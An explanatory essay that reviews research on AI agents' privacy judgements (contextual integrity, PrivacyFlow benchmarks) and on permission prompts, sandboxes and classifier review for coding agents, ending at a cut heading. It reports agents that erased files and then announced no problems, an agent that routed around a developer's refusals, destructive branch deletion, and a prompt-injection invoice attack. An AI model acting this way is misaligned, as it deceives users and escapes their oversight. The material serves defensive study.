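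Even a correct prediction protects the user only if the agent obeys it. *Personalized Privacy Control in LLMs via Attention Head Intervention* (2026) reports that agents may disclose sensitive information against the user's stated preference when sharing it seems appropriate for the task. Wu and colleagues left enforcement to other research, but they planned to run the assistant in the software around the agent, where the agent's language model could not directly access the assistant. That software could withhold the passport number before the model could send it.

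## Can a language model judge whether a disclosure fits its context?

Wu and colleagues' assistant predicts what one person would choose, whereas a system based on contextual integrity has to judge whether a flow of information follows the norms of its context. As Nissenbaum argues in *Contextual Integrity* (2013), the norms that deserve respect are those that serve the context's purposes and values.

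A norm can go against what an individual wants. In *Position*, a 2025 paper on how researchers apply the theory to language models, Yan Shvartzshnaider and Vasisht Duddu give the example of doctors in the United States, who must report certain diseases to the authorities. A patient may feel this betrays their confidence, but reporting serves public health, one of the purposes of healthcare. Norms also differ from laws and majority opinion. Photographing a stranger on a train may be legal and still violate their privacy. A widely accepted norm can also be unjust.

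An agent still has to respect the user's preferences, but those preferences count for much less when the information is about someone else. If an email in the user's inbox mentions a colleague's medical leave, the user's willingness to share it doesn't make sharing it appropriate.

### Norms as rules that a program can check

*Privacy and Contextual Integrity* (Barth, Datta, Nissenbaum and colleagues, 2006) expresses part of the theory in formal logic. A transmission is acceptable if at least one positive norm allows it and no negative norm forbids it. Unlike ordinary access rules, these norms can depend on whom the information is about, and on what people did earlier or must do later.

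For the flight example, a simplified negative norm might be that a passport number may go only from someone acting for its owner to an airline, and only after the owner has chosen an international flight with that airline. In symbols:

send(p, r, m) ∧ contains(m, q, passport number) → acts-for(p, q) ∧ airline(r) ∧ ◆ chose-international(q, r)

Here p is the sender, r the recipient, m the message and q the person the information is about. The symbol ∧ means "and", → means "only if", and ◆ means "at some earlier time". The last condition is the transmission principle. It would stop a booking tool from getting the number of someone who has only flown domestically with the airline. But as written, it would let the tool get the number when booking a domestic flight if the traveller had flown abroad with the same airline last year. Tying the condition to the current booking would prevent this.

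A norm can also impose a later duty, such as deleting the number after the trip. Software can check a log for the earlier booking before it sends anything, but it can't verify in advance that the airline will delete the number. Barth and colleagues report that their logic could express many of the privacy ideas in American laws on health records, children's data and financial data, and that standard methods could check compliance.

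Someone still has to write the norms, and something has to establish the facts they refer to. An email saying that a colleague is "still recovering from the operation" contains medical information, though no label marks it as such. A language model can recognise this and can suggest a norm where nobody has written one, but it can get either wrong.

### From a norm to an agent's decision

Agent systems built on the theory work in roughly the same way. They describe the planned flow of information (who would send what to whom, about whom and why) and compare it with a norm. Then they share the information, withhold it, give a less precise version or ask the user.

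AirGapAgent, from 2024, is an early, simple version. Before the agent talks to an outside party, a separate model picks out the data that the task requires, and the agent sees nothing else. An agent booking a flight would have the travel dates but not the hospital appointment, so it couldn't mention the appointment by mistake. But Staab, Wollschläger and colleagues (2026) point out in *PrivacyFlow* that the selection happens once per task and depends on what the task needs, not on who receives each item. An agent planning a party may need the guests' addresses and food allergies, but the caterer should get only the allergies and the taxi firm only the addresses.

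PrivacyFlow, a system from Google Research and ETH Zurich, considers each recipient separately. It works through five stages before the agent acts:

1. Triage: rate how sensitive the data is, and look for information moving between contexts, such as from a family conversation to a public post.
2. Planning: split the task into steps and list the smallest pieces of information that each recipient needs. For each piece, note whom it is about, who created it and for what purpose. Also note what the recipient already knows.
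3. Inference: simulate what each recipient could work out by combining the new information with the old.
4. Flow analysis: check each flow against the original purpose of the data and, if it concerns other people, against what they have authorised.
5. Verdict: carry out the plan, block it, ask the user, or send it back for revision.

When PrivacyFlow revises a plan, it first tries leaving information out, then making it less precise, then masking part of it, and finally asking the user.

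Staab and colleagues illustrate this with someone who is going away and has found a plant sitter, Cynthia. She needs the door code and the care instructions, but the note containing the code also includes three facts she shouldn't learn. In a pilot study, an ordinary agent handling the same series of tasks revealed the owner's medical situation and that one plant was worth about $5,500.

PrivacyFlow's triage stage flagged the risk of sharing more of the note than the owner had asked for. The planning stage kept only the code and the instructions, and the inference stage checked what Cynthia could still deduce from them. The final stage approved a short email, which a second model then sent. The door code is highly sensitive, but sending it was appropriate because Cynthia was the right recipient and needed it to do what the owner had asked. A filter that removed all passwords and codes would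 have blocked it.

A later task in the series is to tell Cynthia that the owner no longer needs her on the last day. The reason is an update about the owner's discharge after surgery. Even a vaguer explanation, such as "for medical reasons", would reveal a medical problem, so the agent should give no reason.

Follow-up questions can also expose what a vague answer was meant to hide. *Say Something Else* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2026) had seven models draft messages in 792 scenarios and answer two rounds of follow-up questions, after which another model tried to guess the private details. The follow-ups raised the share of exact guesses by 11.8 percentage points when the agent had been vague, 8.3 points when it had left the detail out, and 3.9 points when it had substituted a plausible falsehood, such as a different reason for needing time off work. Substituting a falsehood scored best overall,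 but the score doesn't include the harm of an agent lying in its user's name.

The verdict depends on how much risk remains after revision and how much the disclosure helps with the task:

| Remaining risk | Helps little | Helps somewhat | Helps a lot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Go ahead | Go ahead | Go ahead |
| Moderate | Block | Ask the user | Ask, or go ahead within limits |
| High, user's own data | Block | Block | Ask the user |
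| High, someone else's data | Block | Block | Block |

In the last row, PrivacyFlow doesn't ask the user, however useful the disclosure would be. That fits the theory, because the user generally can't consent for someone else. But it will wrongly refuse when the other person has agreed.

### How well PrivacyFlow worked

Staab and colleagues tested the system on a benchmark they built of 986 sequences, each with four to eight tasks involving mail, calendars and notes. Every secret has a hidden list of the people who may know it. In the table, a sequence counts as leak-free only if no task in it revealed a secret to someone not on its list. The task score runs from 0 to 1.

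| Model | Sequences without a leak: ordinary agent | With PrivacyFlow | Task score: ordinary agent | With PrivacyFlow | Tasks in which PrivacyFlow asked the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 51.6% | 81.7% | 0.85 | 0.76 | 20.6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 52.9% | 75.1% | 0.97 | 0.94 | 3.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 37.8% | 68.8% | 0.96 | 0.91 | 25.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 38.3% | 75.3% | 0.92 | 0.77 | 89.4% |
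| Kimi K2 | 13.0% | 58.8% | 0.89 | 0.78 | 73.2% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 14.6% | 69.8% | 0.90 | 0.72 | 63.4% |

Between 86% and 92% of the ordinary agents' leaks came in tasks they completed successfully, so a user who checked only the result would have missed them. Telling three of the models to preserve privacy made little difference, and Gemini 3.8 Flash leaked slightly more with the instruction.

With Gemini 3.8 Flash, PrivacyFlow's extra reasoning prevented 382 leaks and introduced 57. It also caused 240 new task failures and fixed 73. Of the new failures, 201 came in tasks where neither version leaked anything, so those failures did not protect the user's privacy. Each sequence also took about four times as long.

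In a sample of 200 of the remaining leaks, Staab and colleagues traced 90% to the early stages of triage or planning. About half happened because the plan included more detail than the recipient needed. Another 31% involved a mistake about how sensitive something was or what the user had authorised. In one case, the system took a request for medical information as consent to tell an insurer about a pregnancy and a genetic mutation. The later stages can do little once the plan has described such a disclosure as authorised. The approved plan is also only guidance for the model that carries it out. AirGapAgent is stricter because it withholds some data from its agent, which therefore can't reveal it.

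### Recognising a norm and following it

A model may contain the information it needs to recognise a norm and still break it. Wang, Xiong and Shu (2026) tested this on four small open models in *Do LLMs Know What Is Private Internally?*. They wrote 500 pairs of scenarios. Each pair involved the same person and the same information, but the recipient and the condition for sharing differed, so that sharing was appropriate in one scenario and inappropriate in the other. They then trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to identify which scenarios were appropriate from the models' internal activity at the end of each one, and it was almost always right.

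One of the models, Llama-3.1-8B, then went through 200 role-play scenarios, half of which called for keeping a secret and half for sharing information. It disclosed private information in 85 of the 200 (42.5%). If only the scenarios that called for secrecy could produce a leak, it leaked in 85 of those 100. On ConfAIde, an older benchmark, it leaked in 24% of scenarios, and the worst of the four models leaked in 39%.

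The near-perfect result probably overstates what the models recognise. Wang and colleagues built their scenarios from templates, so the probe may have picked up on wording. When they applied it to ConfAIde, its best score was 0.84, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A probe can also find information that the model never uses. But when they strengthened the internal patterns linked to the information type, the recipient and the condition, Llama's leaks fell from 42.5% to 5%. That suggests the information was usable. It is less clear how far this applies to the much larger models behind current agents. A larger model showed a similar gap in what it wrote: GPT-4 leaked in 22% of scenarios involving several people, and in half of those cases it had acknowledged the need for privacy, according to Mireshghallah (2025), in *What Does It Mean for Agentic AI to Preserve Privacy?*

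The gap also appears in tool calls. Dong and colleagues asked five models to prepare a product offer while other text pressed them to include the customer's age, gender, income bracket and occupation. Depending on the model, protected data ended up in the call in 21% to 75% of sessions. The strictest privacy instructions reduced the overall rate from 67% to 27%. With those instructions, the two DeepSeek models disclosed nothing, but the three Claude models still disclosed data in 8 of 18 sessions. The test covered only 120 sessions and deliberately pressed the models to disclose data, so these rates don't indicate how often this happens in ordinary use.

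Models seem to do worst when the purpose is genuine but the recipient is wrong. Ebead, Formanek and Leibo (2026), in *A Generative Model of Contextual Integrity*, simulated conversations in which one model held private information and another asked for it. In their main test, with Gemini 2.5 Flash, the holder always shared the information when the rightful recipient needed it, and always withheld it when there was no need for it and the requester had no relevant role. Mistakes were more common when a real process needed the data but the requester had no right to it. For example, a shop's marketing team might ask for a buyer's address that the delivery team needs. A system that checks only whether a task needs the data would not detect that the wrong team is asking.

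Other agents' behaviour may also affect disclosure. In Priyanshu, Vijay and Pahwa's *Got a Secret?* (2026), 2,533 agents, each with a private human profile, posted on a simulated social network for 25 simulated days. An agent was much more likely to reveal sensitive information after seeing another agent do so. The paper gives the increase as eightfold in one place and about fivefold in another. Some of the increase may come from the subject of the conversation, since a thread about illness gives several participants reason to mention their health. Leakage rates stayed above 37.8% even with explicit privacy instructions. An agent that takes its norms from what others do could treat oversharing as normal, even though a common practice isn't necessarily a legitimate norm.

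Training can narrow the gap. In *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems*, Lan (2026) used about 700 synthetic examples to train models to reason about contextual integrity. The training substantially reduced inappropriate disclosure while the models remained useful, and the improvement carried over to PrivacyLens, a human-annotated benchmark.

### Whose norms the systems apply

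In *Position*, Shvartzshnaider and Duddu reviewed nine projects that had applied the theory to language models, including AirGapAgent. Seven described flows with all five of the theory's parameters, but all nine replaced its norms with something else, such as laws, survey answers or a rule to share only what the task requires. One relied on eight people's ratings. None used the theory's procedure for deciding whether a flow that breaks a norm is still legitimate. The projects therefore used the theory for little more than labeling flows "appropriate" or "inappropriate". Models may also label the same flow differently when someone rewords the question, and none of the projects allowed for that.

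Kumar, Zimmer and Vitak (2024) observe in *A Roadmap for Applying the Contextual Integrity Framework in Qualitative Privacy Research* that studies of how people use technology also tend to identify appropriate information flows without evaluating them.

PrivacyFlow came later and addresses part of the criticism, because it records the purpose for which information was created and treats other people's data separately. But the same model makes the plan and supplies the norms, and the verdict depends on how the risk compares with the usefulness to the user's task. Nissenbaum's procedure would also consider people outside the conversation.

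The benchmark has a similar weakness, since language models wrote both the scenarios and the lists of who may know each secret. People disagree about what is private, as Xiao and colleagues note, so no such list will suit everyone. Some of the measured errors probably reflect these disagreements or mistakes in the test. Staab and colleagues ran PrivacyFlow on PrivacyLens and examined the 91 leaks it appeared to have caused. They judged only 47 to be genuine. The rest included errors in the test cases and the marking, and nine highly ambiguous cases.

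One reply is that these systems can protect people without applying the whole theory. Cynthia doesn't need to know what the plant is worth, and that is true whether the reason is contextual integrity or just good sense. Shvartzshnaider and Duddu largely accept this. They say the earlier work is still useful but should be described as limiting data or checking compliance, not as preserving privacy in Nissenbaum's sense.

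Some computer scientists reply that the theory itself needs work. *Contextual Integrity through the Lens of Computer Science* identifies gaps that computing research has exposed, and Tschantz, in *Contextual Integrity for Computer Systems*, proposes refining the theory and restating it mathematically. That would make norms easier to check but wouldn't settle which norms are right.

A more promising answer is to have people settle the norms in advance and use models to apply them. Shvartzshnaider and Duddu suggest that experts from different fields deliberate about the norms. Staab and colleagues cite an earlier benchmark, CI-Bench, in which models judged information flows much better when the relevant norm was stated, which is some evidence that this approach would help. It should work best in settings such as hospitals, where roles and purposes are fairly clear, but a general agent will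 keep meeting situations for which nobody has written a norm. Ganesh, More and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy in Context Is Being Overlooked in the Age of General-Purpose LLMs*, recommend building for particular applications because no single privacy tool suits everything people do with a chatbot.

### Which cases should go to the user

It makes sense to ask the user when the user can supply what is missing, which is sometimes a fact, such as whether a friend already knows about a divorce. In one of the benchmark's sequences, a mother arranging support for her son at a new school has two contacts called Lewis, a school psychologist and a divorce lawyer. If the agent can't tell which one she means, briefly asking her is much better than guessing.

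The user should also decide about their own information when there is no settled norm, such as how much to reveal while bargaining over a fare. They should also decide when a norm allows a disclosure but it could do serious harm and can't be undone. An agent shouldn't ask whether Cynthia may have the door code, because the owner has just told it to send the code. It also shouldn't ask the user to approve revealing someone else's secret, though it could ask whether that person has agreed.

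Current systems don't reliably recognise these cases. PrivacyFlow asked the user in 3% of tasks with one model and in 89% of the same tasks with another, under nearly the same instructions. Every task could be solved without revealing a secret to the wrong person, so many of the questions were probably avoidable.

Counting each user-approved request as a success raises GPT-5.4's share of leak-free, reasonably useful sequences from 70% to 98%. But the user was simulated by another language model, which approved most requests. A real person who was asked a question in nine out of ten tasks would soon stop reading the questions carefully.

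A model that rarely asks may not be asking in the right cases. Gemini 3.8 Flash asked in 3.1% of tasks and leaked in 5%. A model reviewed Gemini's 292 leaks and classed 92 as ambiguous because the user's request or the earlier context had arguably authorised the disclosure. Asking could have settled many of those. In most of the other 200, Gemini had probably misjudged the information or the recipient, and it didn't ask because it detected no uncertainty.

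## What developers approve when coding agents ask

PrivacyFlow's tests used a simulated user, but developers answer coding agents' permission requests at work, so their decisions are evidence of what real people approve. Many of these requests are for approval to run a command, because coding agents do much of their work through the shell, the program that runs typed commands.

### Why a command doesn't show its effect

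*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* reproduces an approval prompt from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The user had asked Codex to replace the word "hello" with "replaced" in a file one folder above the project. Codex proposed a script that checks whether the file exists, makes the change with the editing command `sed -i`, and then searches the file for both words. The prompt showed the whole script, and one option was to approve it and not be asked about `sed -i` again.

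The command changed only one word in one file, but the developer had to work that out from a dense line of code. The broader answer is also easy to misjudge, because `sed -i` can edit any file the agent can reach. A developer who chose that answer to save time would be approving later edits they hadn't seen.

That script at least contains the change it will make. `cargo build`, the usual command for compiling a Rust program, reveals much less because it also runs build scripts from the outside packages the project uses. If one of those packages is malicious, its script can read the developer's SSH key, which gives access to other computers, and alter the shell's settings. The prompt would still show only the familiar `cargo build`, so a developer could read it carefully and find no reason to refuse.

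Automatic filters on commands have the same weakness. A filter that blocks `rm`, the standard command for deleting files, won't stop a line of Python that deletes the same file.

### Commands, resources, plans and consequences

Permission prompts can ask about things other than commands, and agents differ in what they ask the user to judge. Michael and Roesner reviewed 21 proposed permission systems and five commercial agents, and sorted them by how users state a permission and how software interprets and enforces it.

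| The prompt asks about | Example | What the user can judge | What the user may not see |
|---|---|---|---|
| A command | Codex asks to run a script | Whether the command looks familiar | Which files it will touch and what other code it will start |
| A resource | Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent, asks to delete files in a folder | Whether the agent should have that power over the folder | Which files it will delete, and why |
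| A plan | *AC4A* can work out the permissions a plan needs and show them for review | Whether the access fits the task | Steps the agent adds later |
| A consequence | *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* uses rules about spending, sending and deleting | Whether they want the outcome | Whether the software has identified the outcome correctly |

A question about a consequence is the easiest to answer, but the software has to work out the consequence before it can ask. When it asks about a command, it can print the text and leave the user to work out what the command would do.

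Four of the five commercial agents that Michael and Roesner tested at least sometimes asked users to approve actions during the task. ChatGPT's chat mode asked about every action that needed permission and offered no way to approve any in advance. Its agent mode, which controls a remote browser, had no permission settings for that browser and opened Gmail without asking.

Twelve of the 21 research proposals reduce how much users have to specify, and only three rely on users to judge actions as they come up. But only six clearly let users change or revoke a permission later. The commercial agents generally did better on this, with exceptions. Cowork, for example, kept its access to a folder in old sessions, so a developer who reopened one would give the agent that access again. Michael and Roesner found no way to withdraw the access permanently except through the operating system or by uninstalling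 the app.

When an agent asks also matters, especially for plans. *When Should Users Check?* (2025) found that agents typically ran a whole task before the user checked the result. Its 48 participants preferred to confirm some steps during the task, since an early mistake can ruin the later steps that depend on it.

### How closely developers look

Of the 115 developers Salerno and colleagues surveyed, 107 had noticed agents asking for permission. In that group, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them and 20.6% said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something".

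These figures probably overstate how careful developers are. In another part of the survey, 70.1% said they paid close attention to permissions, which is hard to reconcile with only 47.7% reading the requests carefully. Approval rates don't show how careful developers are either, because the 93% that Anthropic reports for Claude Code could come from careful people receiving sensible requests or from people who read nothing.

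Three quarters of developers said they looked harder at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 63.6% did so when a request was unexpected. Nearly all (98.1%) were more willing to grant read-only access, while 61.7% said they would never let an agent have sensitive data. These two preferences can conflict, as the `cargo build` example shows. Stealing a key only requires reading it, so a developer who would never agree to that can authorise it unknowingly.

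*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 users of coding agents in August and September 2026. Of these, 64% said they often approved at least one of seven kinds of action without close review. The share for a single kind of action was lowest for reading secrets and other sensitive files (21%) and highest for using the internet or outside services (36%).

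Developers who reviewed code carefully were barely more careful about approving actions. Among those who closely reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% often approved some kind of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others, a difference that could easily be chance. This may be partly because code review gives people something concrete to look at, while approving an action requires them to predict an effect that hasn't happened yet and may never appear in the code. Developers who inspected diffs, which show which lines have changed, also looked more closely at four of the seven kinds of action, including destructive commands.

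Of the developers who knew of at least one security or privacy incident or worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved some actions without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The gap remained after the researchers controlled for how often and how long people had used agents. This doesn't show that warnings make people careless, because people who approve freely may run into more incidents. But it does suggest that telling developers about the danger won't be enough to make them review actions closely.

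Both surveys rely on what people remember and are willing to admit. Wu, Wermke and colleagues point out that approving without a close look can also be reasonable, for instance when an agent runs the same harmless test for the twentieth time. *Habituation at the Gate* uses records of actual behaviour, but they cover code review. Its 400 reviewers approved 30.1% of agents' submissions in the earlier half of their reviews and 36.8% in the later half. Approval of code written by people in the same projects fell over roughly the same months, so reviewers weren't becoming more lenient in general.

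A sandbox, which confines an agent to part of the computer, limits the damage from a careless approval. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 82.2% of respondents said they were more willing to grant permission in a controlled or isolated environment. But when *SideKernel* (2026) surveyed 68 users of coding agents, about a third of whom worked in security, 51.5% had never used a sandbox, and most of those had never considered it.

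### What the damage reports show

The 290 reports in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* date from February 2024 to March 2026 and come mainly from public bug trackers. They include 158 cases of confirmed harm, 49 demonstrated attacks, and 83 weaknesses that hadn't yet caused harm. In the 207 incidents and attacks, agents most often overwrote files (44%) or deleted them (39%), and the rest leaked secrets. About 42% of these cases reached beyond the project folder.

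Users often couldn't rely on the agent to tell them when something had gone wrong. The agent carried on as if nothing had happened in 68% of the cases where the reports recorded its reaction. In one of these, it erased a file and immediately afterward announced that no problems had occurred. There was some permanent loss in 40% of the cases where the reports recorded whether the user could recover.

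The user's review contributed to the problem in 105 of the 290 reports, compared with 168 for the model's mistakes and 218 for the surrounding software. These causes overlap, but many of the problems would have happened even if users had been perfectly attentive. The reports can't show how often agents cause damage, because nobody knows how many sessions went well, and people are more likely to report a wiped drive than a misplaced file.

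The researchers' remedy is YoloFS, a file system that asks about fewer things and asks when the question makes sense. It lets `cargo build` run without a prompt but holds back every change to the user's files until the user accepts it. If a hidden script then tries to read the SSH key, YoloFS stops it and asks about that file by name. A developer can answer that question without understanding the script. This design also fits the distinction Felt and colleagues drew for phones, between actions that people can undo and ones they can't.

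In 11 tests with hidden destructive side effects, agents using YoloFS noticed and reversed the damage in eight. In the other three, the user could still reject the changes. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often as usual with fewer interruptions. YoloFS protects only files, so it can't undo an email or a payment.

### When every step looks harmless

Even a permission prompt that describes an action accurately can leave out what makes it wrong. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to check supplier invoices and send an outside auditor only the summary totals. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks to send report.csv to the auditor.

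The user has allowed the agent to send files, the auditor is the right recipient, and the file name is ordinary. The action breaks the user's instruction only because of where the file's contents came from several steps earlier, so a reviewer who sees only the last step can't detect the violation.

Hossain and colleagues designed a prompt, the Cumulative Consent Ledger, that brings the earlier steps into the question:

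1. A recorder logs what each tool call actually did, without relying on the agent's own account.
2. When the agent creates a file, the software links it to everything the agent used to make it, and to the sources of those items in turn.
3. Before an action with outside consequences, the software compares this history with the user's original instruction. It concludes that the action is allowed, that it breaks the instruction, or that the evidence is incomplete.
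4. The prompt shows the instruction, the exact action and one sentence about their combined effect, with links to the records behind it. Here, the sentence would explain that the agent built the attachment from raw invoice rows.

In a test with 80 volunteers, 20 people saw each of four kinds of prompt. Everyone made 12 decisions, half of them about requests that broke the user's instructions. The ledger prompt in this test didn't show the software's conclusion, so people had to judge for themselves.

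| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| Those details, the instruction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, organised by the ledger | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people the facts. Organising them seems to have helped further, but with so few participants the difference between the ledger and the full log may be due to chance. The ledger did no better than the log when a violation depended on a chain of several steps, and each group approved seven of 30 such requests. People took about twice as long with either the ledger or the log as with the short description, which would add up over dozens of prompts.

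Developers may miss bad requests more often in everyday work than these rates suggest. The participants made only 12 decisions and half the requests were bad, whereas a developer may see hundreds of good requests before a bad one.

The same software can block actions without asking anyone. In tests with a small Llama model as the agent, it cut successful attacks from 52 out of 120 to six, while completed legitimate tasks fell from 104 to 100. In a separate test, it caught 69 of 80 violations that built up over several steps, but only 16 when the researchers removed its memory of earlier steps. It also needs a nearly complete record. When parts were missing and it blocked every uncertain case, agents finished only 76.7% of legitimate tasks.

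### A reviewer who tires

Trying to catch more dangerous requests by showing people every request can backfire, as Turan (2026) shows with a simulation in *Oversight Has a Capacity*. In the simulation, a program called a guard gives each of an agent's actions a risk score from 0 to 100. It lets low-scoring actions run and escalates the rest to a human reviewer.

The reviewer starts out perfect and gets worse after a certain number of requests. If C is that number and n counts the requests so far, the chance of catching a dangerous action is

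r(n) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, n − C))

With C = 25, the reviewer catches every dangerous action in the first 25 requests. By the 45th, reliability falls to 1 − 0.02 × 20 = 0.6, so they miss 40%. From the 65th onwards, they miss 80%.

Turan ran this model on 125 coding actions, with risk scores from fixed rules and a language model, and tried different thresholds for escalation.

| Requests before the reviewer tires | Safest share of actions to escalate | Dangerous actions that got through at that share | Dangerous actions that got through when the guard escalated everything |
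|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

When the guard escalates everything, the reviewer uses up attention on low-risk actions and has less for the rest. If the lowest-scoring third run without review, some harmful actions get through because the guard's scores are imperfect, but the reviewer is less tired when checking the others. If the guard escalates less than the best share of actions, its mistakes outweigh this gain.

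An attacker could exploit the same weakness by hiding one malicious action among harmless ones. If the guard escalates 88% of routine actions, the reviewer will have answered 44 requests after 50 such actions and, with C = 25, will miss the malicious one about 40% of the time. A guard that escalates only 26% keeps the reviewer fresh for about 100 routine actions, but this helps only if the guard still flags the malicious action as risky.

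The result follows from the assumed fatigue, as Turan says, and nobody measured the fatigue curve on real people. The simulated reviewer never recovers by taking a break, and Turan judged 83 of the 125 actions too dangerous to run without approval, a far higher share than most developers would meet. The percentages are therefore a poor guide to any real product. The general argument rests on much weaker assumptions. If each extra question makes people even slightly less careful, asking about harmless actions reduces safety as well as taking up time.

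The least realistic assumption is that a fresh reviewer makes no mistakes. Participants in Hossain and colleagues' study approved between a quarter and a half of unsafe requests in a session of only 12 decisions, which can hardly have exhausted them. Even a rested reviewer can miss a danger because the prompt obscures it.

### When a question is worth asking

Turan's guard can only allow or escalate. A system that can also refuse has three choices, and a simple calculation shows when asking is the best of them. The following rule is an illustration, not a tested policy. It uses five quantities:

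- p, the chance that the action should be refused;
- A, the loss from a wrong grant;
- D, the loss from a wrong refusal;
- c, the cost of asking, including the interruption;
- e, the reviewer's miss rate, meaning how often they approve an action that should be refused.

Allowing the action without asking has an expected loss of pA, because it does harm only when the action is bad. Refusing it has an expected loss of (1 − p)D. Asking always costs c, and the reviewer still lets through a share e of the bad actions, so the expected loss is c + epA. This assumes that the reviewer never refuses a good action. Asking makes sense only if it beats both alternatives:

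min(pA, (1 − p)D) > c + epA

Suppose an agent wants to run a script that has a 5% chance of doing something the developer would refuse (p = 0.05). A wrong grant takes the developer 1,000 minutes to repair (A = 1000), a wrong refusal loses the developer 20 minutes (D = 20), and a question takes one minute of the developer's time (c = 1).

| Choice | Expected loss if e = 0.2 | Expected loss if e = 0.9 |
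|---|---|---|
| Allow without asking | 50 | 50 |
| Refuse without asking | 19 | 19 |
| Ask | 1 + 0.2 × 50 = 11 | 1 + 0.9 × 50 = 46 |

A reviewer who misses one bad action in five is worth asking, but if the reviewer misses nine in ten, the system should refuse without asking. Asking and refusing are equally good at e = 0.36.

The miss rates that Hossain and colleagues measured fall on both sides of that threshold, so whether an agent should ask about the same action can depend on what the prompt shows. With the short description (e = 0.55), asking has an expected loss of 28.5 minutes, and refusing is better. The expected loss from asking falls to about 17.3 minutes with the full log and to 13.1 with the ledger, and in both cases asking is better.

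The simple rule doesn't count the legitimate requests that their participants refused. Including them adds about 2.4 minutes for the log, for a total of 19.6, and about 2.7 minutes for the ledger, for a total of 15.8. The log is then slightly worse than refusing without asking, while the ledger is still better.

Whether the agent should ask depends more on how easily the developer can undo a mistake than on how good the prompt is. If the developer could repair a wrong grant in 20 minutes instead of 1,000, allowing the action would lose an average of one minute. Asking would take at least that long, so the agent should go ahead. Holding back changes to files, as YoloFS does, would make many actions easy to undo.

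The miss rate also rises during the day. With Turan's fatigue curve and C = 25, the reviewer reaches e = 0.36 at the 43rd request. The system should ask about this script before that point and refuse it afterwards. Each question takes a minute to answer and also makes the reviewer less reliable for later ones.

The value of p is the hardest number to supply. Turan had a language model label the 125 actions while playing three reviewers with different attitudes to risk. The pragmatic reviewer considered 87 of them safe, and the cautious one only 45. Real people may disagree less or more, but a system that uses one value of p for everyone will ask some users too often and others too rarely.

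Refusing a request also works only if the agent accepts the refusal. One of Salerno and colleagues' interviewees turned down several requests from Codex while debugging. The agent stopped asking and continued another way, and the developer couldn't tell whether it was still respecting the limits they had set. Developers often want the agent to find another way, for example when it can finish a task without a password. But if a developer refuses because they object to the result, blocking one command doesn't stop the agent from reaching the same result with another.

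## Claude Code's auto mode, in which a model reviews actions for the user

In auto mode, a second model decides whether Claude Code may run a command, and the developer usually sees no prompt. Anthropic introduced auto mode as an option in March 2026, mainly for people who had turned permission prompts off. By December it was the default for new interactive sessions.

Anthropic's argument for auto mode starts from how rarely people refuse permission prompts. In March, Anthropic reported that Claude Code users approved 93% of them, and in August it put the figure at 97%. *Introducing “Approve for me” in Kiro* (Giri and Raina, 2026) reports that users of Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, approved 97.1% of requests in a one-week sample from the command-line version.

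Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents but only 3% of individual requests, which Anthropic cites as a sign that people click through prompts by habit. The two rates aren't really comparable, though, because rejecting a plan is an ordinary way to ask for changes, and a plan contains much more to disagree with.

Users' settings are better evidence that the prompts weren't working. As of June 2026, about half of active command-line users had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt. Many of these rules covered any Python or JavaScript program, which in practice allows almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with all prompts turned off, compared with 13.4% at Kiro.

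### The path of one action

Suppose a developer asks Claude Code to fix a failing test and then "clean up old branches". A branch is a separate line of work on a project's code. Branches can exist on the developer's own computer and on a server that the whole team uses, and the developer hasn't said which ones to delete. Each action that Claude proposes goes through up to four steps:

1. Fixed rules. Claude Code applies the developer's standing rules. Auto mode suspends any rule broad enough to let arbitrary code run, because the riskiest commands would otherwise skip the review.
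2. Reading and editing. Claude can read files and edit those in the project folder without review, apart from a few protected files. The developer can inspect and reverse the edits with version control, which keeps earlier versions of the code.
3. A fast filter. Nearly everything else goes to the classifier, including most shell commands, network requests and calls to outside tools. At this stage it answers only yes or no, without reasoning, and its instructions tell it to lean towards blocking.
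4. A reasoned check. If the filter flags the action, the same model gets the same material again and reasons about it before deciding.

The review of the edit that fixes the test ends at step 2. To clean up the branches, Claude lists the ones on the server and issues a command to delete those whose names match a pattern. The filter flags the command, and the reasoned check blocks it because the request was vague, the deletion would be permanent, and the developer may have meant only the branches on their own computer. Anthropic adapted this example from its incident log, which includes a case where an agent misread an instruction and deleted branches from a server.

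The classifier's instructions are to judge a command by what it would do, not how it looks. If Claude writes a script and then runs it, the classifier has to evaluate the script. This helps with familiar-looking commands that hide their effects, but only if the classifier receives the hidden code. Auto mode lets Claude install packages that the project already lists, so a malicious build script of the kind that `cargo build` runs could probably still get past the classifier and do harm, unless a sandbox limited what it could reach.

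Many of the blocking rules depend on context. At Anthropic, when a report failed to upload to an internal drive, Claude tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site, where it would have reached different recipients, and the classifier blocked the attempt. Another rule bars Claude from putting sensitive details in a message or bug report unless the user has authorised those details for that recipient. In contextual integrity terms, the rule depends on the information type, the recipient and the condition for sharing, not just on whether Claude may use the messaging tool.

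Anthropic also changes the rules over time. In March, the default rules blocked Claude from pushing code directly to a project's main branch, which means uploading changes to the version everyone shares. Anthropic now allows this by default, according to its guide to permission modes, though the classifier still checks what the upload contains. The change applies even to developers who never touched their settings.

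### What the reviewing model receives

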